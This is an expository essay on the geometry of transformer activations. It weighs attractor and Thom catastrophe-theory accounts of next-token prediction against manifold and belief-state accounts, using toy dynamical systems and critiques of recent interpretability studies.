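# Do language models predict by attractors and low-dimensional manifolds? The geometry of activations and Thom's structural stability

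## How a transformer predicts a token, and what "attractor" and "structural stability" mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. The standard design, the transformer, turns the text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and changes them step by step until the last vector determines the prediction. A vector of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so we can describe the process geometrically, by where the points lie, how they move, and whether they settle.

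Researchers describe that geometry in competing ways. One account borrows from René Thom (1923–2002), a French topologist and Fields medallist who studied how stable forms arise and give way to one another. In this account, the vectors follow low-dimensional paths into stable states, as a ball rolls into a hollow. A second account treats prediction as computation on curved surfaces and does not require the vectors to settle into stable states. A third explains prediction mainly by single directions in the space, each standing for a concept, and by small circuits of components that combine them. The dispute uses terms from the theory of dynamical systems, the mathematics of states that change under a rule, and much of the disagreement arises because people apply the same word to different processes.

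### From text to probabilities

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly coincide with words, but other languages break into smaller pieces. For example, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. In the book's running example of prediction, an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the string "So long and thanks for".

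Each token has its own vector of d numbers in an embedding table, and the model adds information about the token's position. In the original transformer of 2017, d was 512. The vector then passes up a column of blocks, or layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual height of the column at 12 to 96 blocks or more. No block throws the old vector away. It reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back in:

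xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

Here xₗ stands for the vectors at layer l, and fₗ for the function that layer computes. The running sum at one token position is called the residual stream, and its vector at a given layer is called an activation.

The update fₗ has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention, unlike the MLP, carries information between positions. It multiplies each activation by three learned matrices to make a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it scores every position j up to and including i by taking the dot product of i's query with j's key and dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each of those vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, giving weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Several of these operations,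 called heads, run in parallel (eight in the original design), and another matrix merges their outputs into a single vector with d entries. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", heavy weights on "chicken" and "road" make sense at the last position, since "it" could refer to either.

The MLP, which Jurafsky and Martin call the feedforward layer, processes each position separately, so information from other tokens can enter a token's activation only through attention. The MLP expands the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero and projects the result back down to d dimensions. Its weights are shared across positions but differ between layers.

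In the common "prenorm" arrangement, each part of the model receives a normalised copy of the stream, made by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The stream itself is unchanged. Doubling the length of an activation therefore doesn't change what the next part receives, but an update of a given size turns the longer vector less. Whether two activations appear to converge can depend on whether we measure the distance or the angle between them.

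After the last block the model takes the activation at the final position, normalises it and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the sampling temperature. At a given T, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. In the example, the gap between "all" and "the" is ln(0.44/0.33), about 0.29, which gives odds of 4 to 3 at T = 1 and 16 to 9 at T = 0.5. To write text, the program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the input and runs the whole stack again. After "all" is appended, the illustrative model gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

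### Depth, generation and training

A dynamical system is defined by a state, a step and a rule. A transformer can be treated as one in three ways, each with its own state, step and rule. Farid (2026) describes these as three clocks in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

| Process | State | One step | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth dynamics | the activations at all positions, xₗ | one layer | xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ) |
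| Generation dynamics | the text so far, sₙ | one new token | draw yₙ₊₁ from softmax(z(sₙ)/T), then append it to sₙ |
| Training dynamics | the model's weights, θₜ | one update by the optimiser | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) |

In the last row, L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a batch of training text. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient before applying it.

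Each step of generation and each step of training includes a complete run through the layers. Generation doesn't change the weights, and a single training step changes them only slightly, so the weights are effectively fixed during a run through the layers or the generation of a text.

### A ball in two wells

Most of the vocabulary needs nothing more than a ball on a line. Let the height of the ground at x be

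V(x) = x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx

and let the ball roll through something thick like syrup, so that it has no momentum and its speed equals the downhill slope: dx/dt = −x³ + ax + b. The constants a and b shape the ground. At a = 1 and b = 0 there are two wells, with their bottoms at x = −1 and x = +1, and a hilltop between them at 0. Now let the ball move in small jumps of time 0.1:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + 0.1(xₙ − xₙ³)

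This has the form of the residual update, with one number in place of thousands and the same function at every step.

A fixed point is a state that the rule does not change. The ball has three fixed points, at −1, 0 and +1. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that nearby trajectories approach and then stay near. The bottoms of the two wells, at −1 and +1, are attractors, but the hilltop at 0 is not, because a ball that starts at 0.001 rolls away from it. The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points whose trajectories end there. Every negative starting point is in the basin of the left well, and every positive one is in the basin of the right well.

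That definition of an attractor is common but not universal. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, surveyed the definitions then in use and found no agreement on which was most useful. A 1964 definition required only that all nearby trajectories eventually approach the set, even if they first moved far from it. Most later authors added some requirement of stability, which Milnor dropped. He defined a closed set as an attractor if a randomly chosen starting point has a positive probability of converging to it, and if no smaller closed set attracts the same points, apart from a set of probability zero. Such an attractor need not be small. If a circle is repeatedly rotated by an irrational fraction of a full turn, the whole circle is the only attractor, even though no point settles anywhere. Saying that a system has an attractor therefore doesn't imply compression or a short list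 of end states, which need separate evidence.

A contraction is a map that brings any two nearby points closer together. For the ball, the derivative of one jump, 1 + 0.1(1 − 3x²), measures this. It is 0.8 at the bottom of either well, so the gap between two balls near +1 shrinks by a fifth at each jump. On the hilltop it is 1.1, so the gap between two balls near 0 grows by a tenth. In many dimensions the derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian, which describes how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the stretching per step, about −0.22 at a well bottom.

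The ball's rule contracts distances only where |x| is above 0.577. Two balls at 0.2 and 0.3 move apart for a while, even though they share a basin and will finish at the same point. So a layer that stretches distances is not, on its own, evidence against an attractor further along. Finding that layers contract distances would not straightforwardly support the attractor account either. Repeatedly applying a map that contracts everywhere by at least a fixed factor brings every start to the same point, so a model built that way could not predict "all" in one context and "the" in another. If a model selects words by settling into different wells, its layers have to expand distances somewhere, along the ridges between basins.

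### Where the transformer strains the definition

Attractors describe a system's long-run behavior, but a transformer has a finite number of layers. Farid puts that number at between 6 and about 100 and concludes that finite-time versions must replace attractors and Lyapunov exponents. For example, the ball released at 0.5 reaches 0.89 after twelve jumps and is clearly settling into its well. Released at 0.01, it reaches only 0.03 after twelve jumps and needs 55 to pass 0.9. Twelve snapshots of that second run would show a slow drift away from an unstable point, but not the well where the ball eventually settles.

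The rule also changes at every step through depth, because each layer has its own weights. In the toy example, this would mean picking new values of a and b before every jump, so the wells would shift as the ball moved. There is no reason to expect a fixed point of layer 5 to be a fixed point of layer 6. Neighbouring trajectories can still approach a common path as they move up through the layers, but that is different from converging to a point. Because attention brings in information from other positions, the state of the depth dynamics is the whole array of activations, one per token, and the activation at a single position is only part of it. Two runs can have identical activations at one position and differ there at the next layer because the surrounding tokens differ.

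Generation looks more promising for finding attractors, because the weights stay fixed and there can be thousands of steps. But the state is the whole context, which grows with each token, so the process never returns to an earlier state. When a model writes the same phrase over and over, only the recent tokens repeat. Farid therefore treats statements about loops and attractors in generation as statements about a projection of the state. Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so at any positive temperature the model can leave the loop at each step. Unless the chance of leaving falls towards zero as the repetition continues, the loop is a metastable state, which holds trajectories for a long time but is not an attractor.

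Training comes closest to the textbook picture of a ball rolling downhill, with the loss as the ground. But the loss changes with each random batch of text and can shift with the statistics of the data over a run, and engineers change the learning rate on a schedule. Even when the loss is fixed, the step size matters. Farid runs gradient descent on the same double well, at a = 1 and b = 0, with increasingly large steps. Once the step size passes 1, the bottoms of the two wells stop being attractors, and the ball overshoots and bounces between two points, then four as the steps grow. Near 1.6 it hops chaotically between the wells. So whether the bottom of a well attracts the ball depends on the update rule as well as the loss.

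### Manifolds and dimension

A manifold here is a smooth surface, possibly curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The intrinsic dimension of a data set is the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate its points. Suppose the ball has 511 more coordinates, for a total of 512, the width of the original transformer, and the ground rises steeply along each new one, as 4y². A jump of 0.1 multiplies each extra coordinate by 0.2, so after five jumps about 0.0003 of any starting displacement in those coordinates is left, while the ball has barely moved along x. A cloud of such balls then lies approximately on a line in the 512-dimensional space, so its intrinsic dimension is 1.

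The Jacobian of those five jumps combined contains the same information. It transmits changes along x at appreciable strength and nearly erases all others, so its effective rank, the number of independent directions a matrix transmits appreciably, is close to 1.

A curved shape can have a lower intrinsic dimension than the smallest flat subspace that contains it. For example, a thread wound into a spiral spring doesn't fit in a plane, but the distance along the thread is enough to locate any point on it. A method that looks for flat subspaces will give a dimension of three, while one that accounts for curvature will give one. If the thread had enough bends, the flat method could give all 512 dimensions.

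Activations can lie on a low-dimensional manifold without being attracted to it. Suppose a researcher feeds a model a thousand prompts that differ only in one number, such as a year. If the activations vary smoothly with the year, they will lie on a curve whether or not the layers pull activations toward it, because the inputs varied in only one way. To test whether the curve attracts, the researcher has to move an activation off it and check whether later layers bring it back.

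### Moving the ball and changing the ground

A state is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it while the system is held fixed. The bottom of each well is stable in this sense, because a ball nudged from 1 to 1.1 rolls back. Pushing an activation in the model corresponds to moving the ball.

Structural stability concerns a disturbance to the system rather than to the ball. Setting b = 0.1 tilts the ground a little. The bottoms move to about −0.95 and 1.05 and the hilltop to −0.10, but there are still two wells with a hill between them, and every trajectory corresponds to one in the original system. A system is structurally stable if its qualitative behaviour survives all sufficiently small changes to the system. *Structural stability* (Pugh and Peixoto, 2008) gives the exact definition for a smooth, reversible map f of a compact space onto itself. The map f is structurally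 stable if, for every map g close enough to f in both its values and its first derivatives, a continuous and continuously reversible change of coordinates h turns one into the other, so that h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for all x. The change of coordinates can stretch distances, but it preserves the number of fixed points and the layout of the basins.

A larger tilt can remove one of the wells. This happens when the well's bottom meets the hilltop, where the slope and curvature of V are both zero. Zero curvature gives 3x² = a, and substituting that into the equation for zero slope gives 4a³ = 27b². For a = 1, |b| is about 0.385. As b rises slowly from 0 to this value, a ball in the left well moves gradually from −1 to −0.577. The well then disappears, and the ball rolls to 1.155. This is a catastrophe in Thom's sense, a sudden change of stable state caused by a smooth change in conditions. Setting b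 back to 0 does not return the ball to the left well, because the right-hand well holds it until b falls to −0.385. Mathematicians call this arrangement the cusp, one of seven basic forms in Thom's classification of catastrophes with up to four adjustable constants.

At exactly the critical tilt, whether the point −0.577 is an attractor depends on the definition. Every ball that starts to its left moves toward it, while every ball that starts to its right moves away. Milnor calls such a point one-sided stable, and it is an attractor by his definition but not by the stricter one. Slightly beyond the critical tilt, there is no fixed point on the left, but the ground is still nearly flat where the well used to be. With b = 0.39, a ball needs some 300 jumps of 0.1 to cross the flat stretch. The spot is therefore metastable, and someone who watched for only a hundred jumps would probably report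 an attractor.

The two kinds of stability are independent. When a = 0 and b = 0, V is x⁴/4, which has a single well at 0. The bottom of the well is Lyapunov stable, since a displaced ball comes back, but the system is not structurally stable, because raising a to 0.01 splits the well into two, at −0.1 and +0.1. The hilltop at a = 1 is structurally stable, since every slightly altered landscape also has a hilltop, but it is not Lyapunov stable, because a ball placed near it rolls away. So evidence that a model recovers from small changes to its activations does not show that its geometry would survive a change to its weights.

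It is also easy to lose track of which kind of disturbance an experiment applies, because the three processes share parts. The weights are the state of the training dynamics and the rule of the depth dynamics, so a small change to them moves the ball in the first case and reshapes the landscape in the second. Changing an early word in the prompt gives the whole array of activations a different starting point, but if we follow only the last token's activation, the same edit appears to tilt the landscape. Anyone who claims that a language model undergoes catastrophes has to specify which quantities correspond to a and b.

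A large system is not necessarily structurally stable. Structurally stable continuous flows are typical on a two-dimensional surface, and the American mathematician Stephen Smale at first hoped that the same would hold in general, but he then found higher-dimensional systems that no small adjustment can make structurally stable. Thom's classification also assumes that motion comes from a height function, as the ball's does. A transformer layer's update need not follow the downhill slope of any function.

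Thom took much of his inspiration from the embryologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a developing tissue as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. Waddington called such a valley a chreod, a path of development to which a disturbed system tends to return. Franceschelli (2017), in *Arguments of Stability in the Study of Morphogenesis*, recounts how Thom redefined the chreod as a region of parameter values in which a process is structurally stable. Waddington objected that this described how a system holds a steady state but not how it returns to a moving path. Thom conceded in 1989 that structural stability, because it is global and topological, could not account for a kind of buffering that is local and depends on distances.

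## The view that prediction settles into stable states along fixed paths

People can ask the same question in thousands of ways, and a useful model gives much the same answer to nearly all of them. The model must also turn a computation on continuous numbers into a preference for one token. A system with basins of attraction would do both. Prompts that differ only in wording would start at different points in one basin and finish close together, with small errors shrinking along the way. The boundaries between basins would turn gradual differences in context into definite choices. This is probably the best argument for the attractor account, and Thom started from a similar puzzle about human language.

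### Thom on words and sentences

Thom's *Structural Stability and Morphogenesis* (1972) opens with the question of how people recognise the same thing despite its endlessly varied appearances. He answered that the world is in constant motion but contains forms stable enough to name. Semioticon's *Catastrophe Theoretic Semantics*, a lecture on his theory of meaning, describes how he extended this idea to language. He thought the meaning of a sentence was a continuous shape organised by the verb, which links a small number of participants. In his view, a basic sentence describes a conflict between those participants over a region of space and time. He rejected the idea that each word carries a fixed unit of meaning, which grammar then combines with others.

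Thom's favourite example was "The cat eats the rat". He drew it as two lines running through time, one for each animal, with the rat's line ending where it meets the cat's. The ball's landscape has two wells at first, and then the rat's well disappears, so the sentence type corresponds to a catastrophe. Thom counted about 16 such patterns and thought they applied equally to physical events, thought and language.

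The number is small because of Thom's classification theorem, which lists seven types of catastrophe. Which types can occur depends on how many control variables a system has (the a and b of the ball's landscape), not on how many numbers describe its state. This makes the theorem attractive to anyone who studies activations with thousands of entries. Thom stopped at four controls because he read them as the three dimensions of space plus time, as the linguist Wildgen (2020) explains in *L'apport de l'épistémologie de René Thom à la sémiotique*, but nothing limits a language model's context to four controls. Wildgen, who spent decades developing Thom's semantics, replaced the list of seven with a longer, purely mathematically defined list by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold.

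Thom linked his theorem to grammar through a perceived resemblance. According to Wildgen, he "saw" the theorem's structure in the French linguist Lucien Tesnière's list of the ways a verb can combine with participants. Semioticon also draws a loose parallel between the seven catastrophes and the number of cases in Greek, Sanskrit and Latin, though grammars usually count five cases in ancient Greek, six or seven in Latin and eight in Sanskrit.

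### The catastrophe controversy

In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann criticised such applications in *Nature*, arguing that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated what catastrophe theory could do in biology and the social sciences. They said the modellers relied on far-fetched assumptions and drew conclusions that the mathematics did not support. One of their main targets was the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman, who had modelled subjects such as aggression in dogs. Defenders pointed to physics, where the theory describes, for example, the bright lines that form when a curved surface focuses light.

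Wildgen reports that Zeeman kept to physical and biological applications after the controversy. Thom instead argued for theories that are qualitative but mathematically exact, and wanted people to judge them by the understanding they give rather than by measured predictions. This position protects his semantics from refutation, but it also gives a sceptic little reason to accept that semantics.

People who apply the attractor account to language models don't need Thom's defence, because researchers can record every activation, shift it in any direction and rerun the same prompt. Nobody could do this with a speaker's mind in 1972. The account can therefore meet the critics' standard if its supporters state what they expect to measure.

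### Who borrowed from Thom, and who did not

Much of the talk of attractors in language models came from sources other than Thom. A 2023 post by Jan K on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, proposed a "semiotic physics" of generated text. The name resembles the "semiophysics" of Thom's 1988 book, but neither the post nor the discussion below it mentions Thom. The post takes the concepts of attractors and basins from general dynamical systems theory and applies them to how models generate text. It calls a sequence an attractor if small changes to the starting text don't substantially change the continuation.

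The post's main example is a coin that a language model "flips" by writing 0 or 1. After four or five identical results in a row, the model tends to keep repeating that result. The post at first claimed that the probability of any particular text must fall to zero as the text grows, but readers found a counterexample. If the chance of breaking off after n repeats is 1/n, the run is certain to end eventually, but if the chance is 1/n^1.001, there is a positive probability that the run never ends. Another reader suggested that a model with a limited context and a softmax output always keeps some minimum chance of leaving the loop, which would make the loop metastable. Jan K also conceded that a term like "attractor landscape" does not solve anything by itself.

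In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram uses attractors to explain how a neural network recognises handwritten digits. He compares the task to going to the nearest coffee shop from any point in a city, and calls the area around each shop a basin. But a network can assign each point to the right shop in a single pass, without moving it there in stages. For text, Wolfram instead asks whether "semantic laws of motion" govern the path that a growing passage traces through a space of meanings. He plots 40 steps of such a path and admits that it "seems like a mess".

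William Benzon, who studies literature and cognition, connects Wolfram's paths with his own work on stories. He finds that the hero stories he gets from ChatGPT go through five stages: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. The stories follow a common path, but we can't tell from these stages alone whether a story pushed off the path would return to it. In *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, Kelly argues more generally for explaining generation by its trajectories, in terms of persistent regimes and the thresholds between them.

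The view also draws on neuroscience. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) took their approach from studies of brain activity and reported "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers". *I found catastrophe geometry in GPT-2's residual stream* uses Thom's own theory, citing his 1972 book and interpreting a sharp switch in a small model's output as a fold, the simplest of the seven catastrophes. Few studies seem to draw on Thom this directly, and neither of the two described below cites him.

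### Five testable claims

For depth dynamics, the view comes to five claims:

1. Related inputs converge. As prompts with similar meanings pass through the layers, their activations get closer to one another.
2. Disturbed states return. If a researcher pushes an activation off its path, later layers bring it back.
3. Change between states is abrupt. When a researcher moves an activation steadily from one state towards another, the prediction holds for a while and then switches.
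4. The paths are few and low-dimensional. A handful of coordinates is enough to say where an activation is and where it is going.
5. The pattern survives changes to the model. After a small change to the weights, the same stable states exist in the same arrangement.

All five claims have counterparts in generation, with new tokens in place of layers. The fifth is Thom's structural stability. Some of the claims can be true while others are false, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest. Recording activations is enough to test convergence and dimension, but testing the other three requires an intervention.

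### Layers as contractive maps

Chytas and Singh (2026) state the view most explicitly in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 28 prompts about four fictional worlds: Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and The Lord of the Rings. The seven prompts about each world shared almost no keywords, yet at layer 24 their activations formed four clear groups. Programming languages separated best at layer 19, works of literature at layer 18 and natural languages at layer 27. Similar groups appeared in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

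Chytas and Singh explain the groups with an iterated function system, a construction from the study of fractals. It consists of a finite set of contractions f₁, …, f_N on a complete metric space (one without gaps). Applying all of them to a set S and pooling the results gives

F(S) = f₁(S) ∪ … ∪ f_N(S)

Exactly one non-empty compact set S*, called the attractor, satisfies F(S*) = S*. Applying F repeatedly to any other non-empty compact set produces sets that converge to S*. For example, if the maps are x/3 and x/3 + 2/3 and the starting set is the interval from 0 to 1, the first application removes the middle third, the second removes the middle third of each remaining piece, and the sets converge to a fractal called the Cantor set. With only one map, the attractor is that map's fixed point.

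For the model, they propose one map per concept, φ(v) = Mv + t, where M is a matrix and t a vector. They look for the M, t and number of repetitions k that best carry the activations at layer 0 to those at the layer where the groups form. If v* is the map's fixed point, then

φᵏ(v) = v* + Mᵏ(v − v*)

so the distance to v* shrinks with each repetition, provided that M shortens every vector. If M shortened every vector by at least a fifth, ten repetitions would leave at most 11% of the original distance.

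But Chytas and Singh impose that condition on M before fitting it, so the fitted map has an attractor whatever the model's layers do. They report neither a measured rate of contraction for the real layers nor the error of the fit. Even a close fit would not prove much, because there are only a small number of prompts for each concept, while M alone has almost 17 million adjustable entries (each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers).

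The argument also has a gap, because it gives each concept its own contraction while the model has only one stack of layers. Applying the Harry Potter map to a prompt requires first distinguishing that prompt from a Star Wars one, which is a large part of what the theory was supposed to explain. The paper also doesn't test whether the groups satisfy F(S*) = S* under the model's own layers, for example whether layer 25 leaves a group from layer 24 where it was.

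In practice, the "attractor" in the experiments is an average. For each concept, Chytas and Singh take the mean activation at the layer that best separates the concepts, then compare activations with this mean, add it or subtract it. The results are good:

- On a benchmark for making models "forget" invented authors, they block an answer when its activation is too similar to an author's mean. With 1% of the authors to forget, overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.67 to 0.48, and general usefulness stayed at 62.67. With 10%, overlap was 19.54, while the best rival with comparable usefulness reached 6.94.
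- Subtracting the mean of toxic texts at layer 16 cut a toxicity score from 71.60 to 37.66. An existing method that needs paired examples reached 39.54 and preserved more of the original wording.
- Adding the mean for a programming language made the model translate code into that language without an instruction to do so.

These successes show that the averages contain usable information about concepts, but not that the layers pull activations towards the averages. Adding a vector could work just as well if the model represented concepts as directions. Chytas and Singh motivate the additions by changing the dynamics from dx/dt = f(x) to dx/dt = f(x) + λ(y − x), where y is the target. With a large enough λ, the extra term creates a pull towards y even if the original system has no attractors.

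One of their applications counts against a strong version of the view. Models that describe pictures sometimes invent objects, and Chytas and Singh suggest that such a model starts near a "visual attractor" and drifts towards a text-only one. They reduce these errors by adding the visual vector again at every generation step. If the model drifts away from the visual state without this help, that state is at best metastable.

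An experiment with arithmetic is more favourable to this view. Chytas and Singh added a vector for "subtract 2" and gave the model a three-digit number without any instruction. The model answered correctly 19% of the time when the vector was averaged over examples of all lengths, and 43% when it was averaged over three-digit examples alone. The overall average therefore seems to fall between the places that the model uses, as we would expect if there were several separate stable states, although separate clusters would give the same result.

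### Convergence or clustering

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, set out to measure convergence directly. They studied GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have 12, 22 and 28 layers. For this test they used 30 prompts: ten about animals, ten about vehicles and ten about emotions. After scaling every activation to length one, they computed a convergence index at each layer:

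CI(l) = D_between(l) − D_within(l)

D_within is the average distance between prompts in the same category, and D_between is the average distance from those prompts to all the others. The index started near zero and rose from about the middle of each network. It peaked a few layers before the end, at 0.41 in GPT-2, 0.58 in TinyLlama and 0.53 in Qwen2.5. Shuffling the category labels reduced the peaks to between 0.02 and 0.03.

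The control makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether similar prompts came together, because the index also rises when different categories move apart. Suppose two animal prompts lie on a circle at 0° and 20°, and two vehicle prompts at 40° and 60°. The index is 0.33. If a layer doubles every angle, the animals move to 0° and 40° and the vehicles to 80° and 120°. The index rises to 0.56, although the two animals are now about twice as far apart. Any small push to one of the four prompts would also double, so nothing in this system attracts. Shuffling the labels would still lower the index. Chytas and Singh choose their layers by a similar measure, the distance between concept means minus the spread within each concept, so the same doubt applies to their groups.

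Pandey and colleagues also plot the animal prompts converging, but they fit the projection to activations at layer 0, so it may not show differences that appear in other directions in later layers.

The angles between the activations of related prompts can shrink without the layers contracting anything. Suppose attention responds to the word "wizard" in two prompts by adding the same vector to both final activations. Activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Adding (3, 3) to each gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine similarity is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, but the distance between them is unchanged. If a researcher displaced one of them before the addition, it would be displaced by the same amount afterwards.

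Other measurements in the study fit poorly with settling. If activations came to rest, each layer's activation would point almost exactly the same way as the one before. Pandey and colleagues report cosine similarities between neighbouring layers of 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half of the network (turns of about 32 to 46 degrees per layer) and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter (about 46 to 53 degrees). Untrained copies of the models, with random weights, had similarities above 0.92 throughout, so by this measure they were closer to rest than the trained ones. Even without coming to rest, activations for related prompts could still approach a common moving path.

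The study also followed ambiguous words, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. In GPT-2, the distance between the two activations grew from 0.11 at the start to 0.67 at the last layer, and they began to separate about a fifth of the way through the layers. The researchers call this a bifurcation, but they describe a gradual commitment over many layers. Attention would separate the two activations anyway by bringing in different neighbouring words. The numbers also need checking, because the text gives a 5.6-fold increase while the caption of the corresponding plot gives 6.5 "in mock data".

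The index rose across three separately trained models, which gives some support to the claim that the geometry doesn't depend on one exact set of weights, but doesn't show what happens when one model is changed slightly. Pandey and colleagues state that their findings are observational. To test causation, they propose activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation partway through the network and observes the effect on the output. Patching would test for an attractor only if the researcher also checked whether the altered activation rejoined its group.

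## The view that prediction is computation on curved surfaces

Many quantities that help predict text vary smoothly or in a cycle, such as the number of characters already in a line or the month of the year. On this view, a model stores such a quantity as a position on a curve or surface in activation space, and its layers compute by rotating, bending and reading these shapes. The activations do not have to settle into attractors, and settling could even do harm. If layers pulled a count of 42 characters towards one of a few favoured counts, they would erase the exact count needed for the prediction.

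Even clear evidence that a model uses a curve does not refute the attractor account, because it is compatible with a weaker kind of attraction in which the layers cancel a push off the curve but not a push along it.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

The most exact version of the account starts from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token at each step with probabilities that depend on the state. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the model stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. State A emits 0 with probability 0.8, and state B does so with probability 0.3. Otherwise each emits 1.

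An observer who knows these numbers starts with even odds and sees a 0. The chance of a 0 was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, and A accounts for 0.40 of that, so the belief in A rises to 0.40/0.55 = 0.727. The state may then switch, which brings the belief to 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The next token is therefore 0 with probability 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641. The observer can forget the token, because the belief contains all the information that past tokens carry about future ones.

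Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write both steps as one formula:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the row of beliefs, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting token x and moving from one state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new beliefs sum to one. For a 0 in the example, the rows of the matrix are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27), and the formula takes the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.682 in one step. With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Such a shape is called a simplex, whatever its number of dimensions.

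The beliefs in this example have an attractor. If p is the belief in A, a 0 changes it to 0.1 + 0.64p/(0.3 + 0.5p), and a 1 changes it to 0.1 + 0.16p/(0.7 − 0.5p). If two observers start with different beliefs and read the same tokens, each token adds the same amount to both observers' log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the difference between them stays the same. The amount is 0.98 for a 0 and −1.25 for a 1. Allowing for a switch of state then shrinks the difference by at least a fifth. Both maps are therefore contractions on the log-odds scale, which gives the same construction that Chytas and Singh borrowed from fractals, but with one map per token instead of one per concept. The attractor is the set of all beliefs from 0.134 to 0.851, which are the limits after endless runs of 1s and 0s respectively. If the states persisted with probability only 0.7 and emitted 0 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05,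 every token would move the belief below 0.35 or above 0.65, and the attractor would be full of gaps, like the Cantor set.

This attractor describes how the belief changes from token to token. Each new token updates the belief by Bayes's theorem, so the incoming text keeps moving it around the set. Convergence across layers is a separate claim, because a network could compute the belief in an early layer and carry it unchanged to the last without any layer contracting anything.

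Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks hold such beliefs. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens, whose possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. They then used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream that best matched the ideal observer's beliefs, and the fractal appeared there. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

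In the two-state example, the probability of a 0 is 0.3 + 0.5p, so the belief and the prediction carry the same information, and a network trained to give the right prediction would have to encode the belief. Shai and colleagues also tried a harder process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which call for the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's activations followed distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between predictions poorly (0.31). But this geometry appeared only when the researchers pooled the activations of all layers, and was absent from the final layer alone. Their theory allows this, because the network can merge beliefs that lead to the same prediction once it no longer needs to distinguish them. This merging is a kind of convergence, but a projection that discards a coordinate would also produce it.

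The exact update requires the previous belief, but an attention head adds up information from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) modifies the equations of optimal prediction to fit this constraint. The modified equations predicted the attention pattern and the shapes that appear partway through the computation.

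Language presumably depends on many hidden variables, and the number of dimensions needed to represent a joint belief about them grows quickly. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five processes, each of which needs two numbers to describe a belief. Tracking the processes separately takes ten dimensions, while a joint belief over all their combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. The trained network used about ten, with a perpendicular subspace for each process. When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, so that tracking them separately lost information, networks still learned the separate solution first and added dimensions later. The paper calls this solution an "attractor", but the networks eventually leave it, so it is a metastable state of the training dynamics.

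### From toy processes to language

Beliefs can also be read from the activations of pre-trained models, though it is less clear that the models use them. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary language models sequences generated by hidden Markov models. In Qwen-3-1.7B, an open model with 28 layers, a linear read-out recovered the ideal observer's belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. To test whether the model used this belief, they replaced its activation on one sequence with the activation from another. In most layers, the prediction shifted accordingly. In the first three layers, on a slowly changing process, the belief was already readable, but even replacing the whole activation at that position did not shift the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, another open model, the belief was readable but the swaps did not shift the prediction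 at all.

Replacing a summary of the last few tokens steered Qwen better across conditions than replacing any other quantity tested. Dai and colleagues conclude that the models approximate with short windows and do not carry out the ideal observer's step-by-step inference. The two-state example suggests why these two methods are hard to tell apart. An old token's influence on the log-odds falls by at least a fifth per step, so at most 11% remains after ten steps, and an observer who remembers only the last ten tokens has nearly the right belief. The belief that can be read from a model's activations could therefore be a by-product of short memory.

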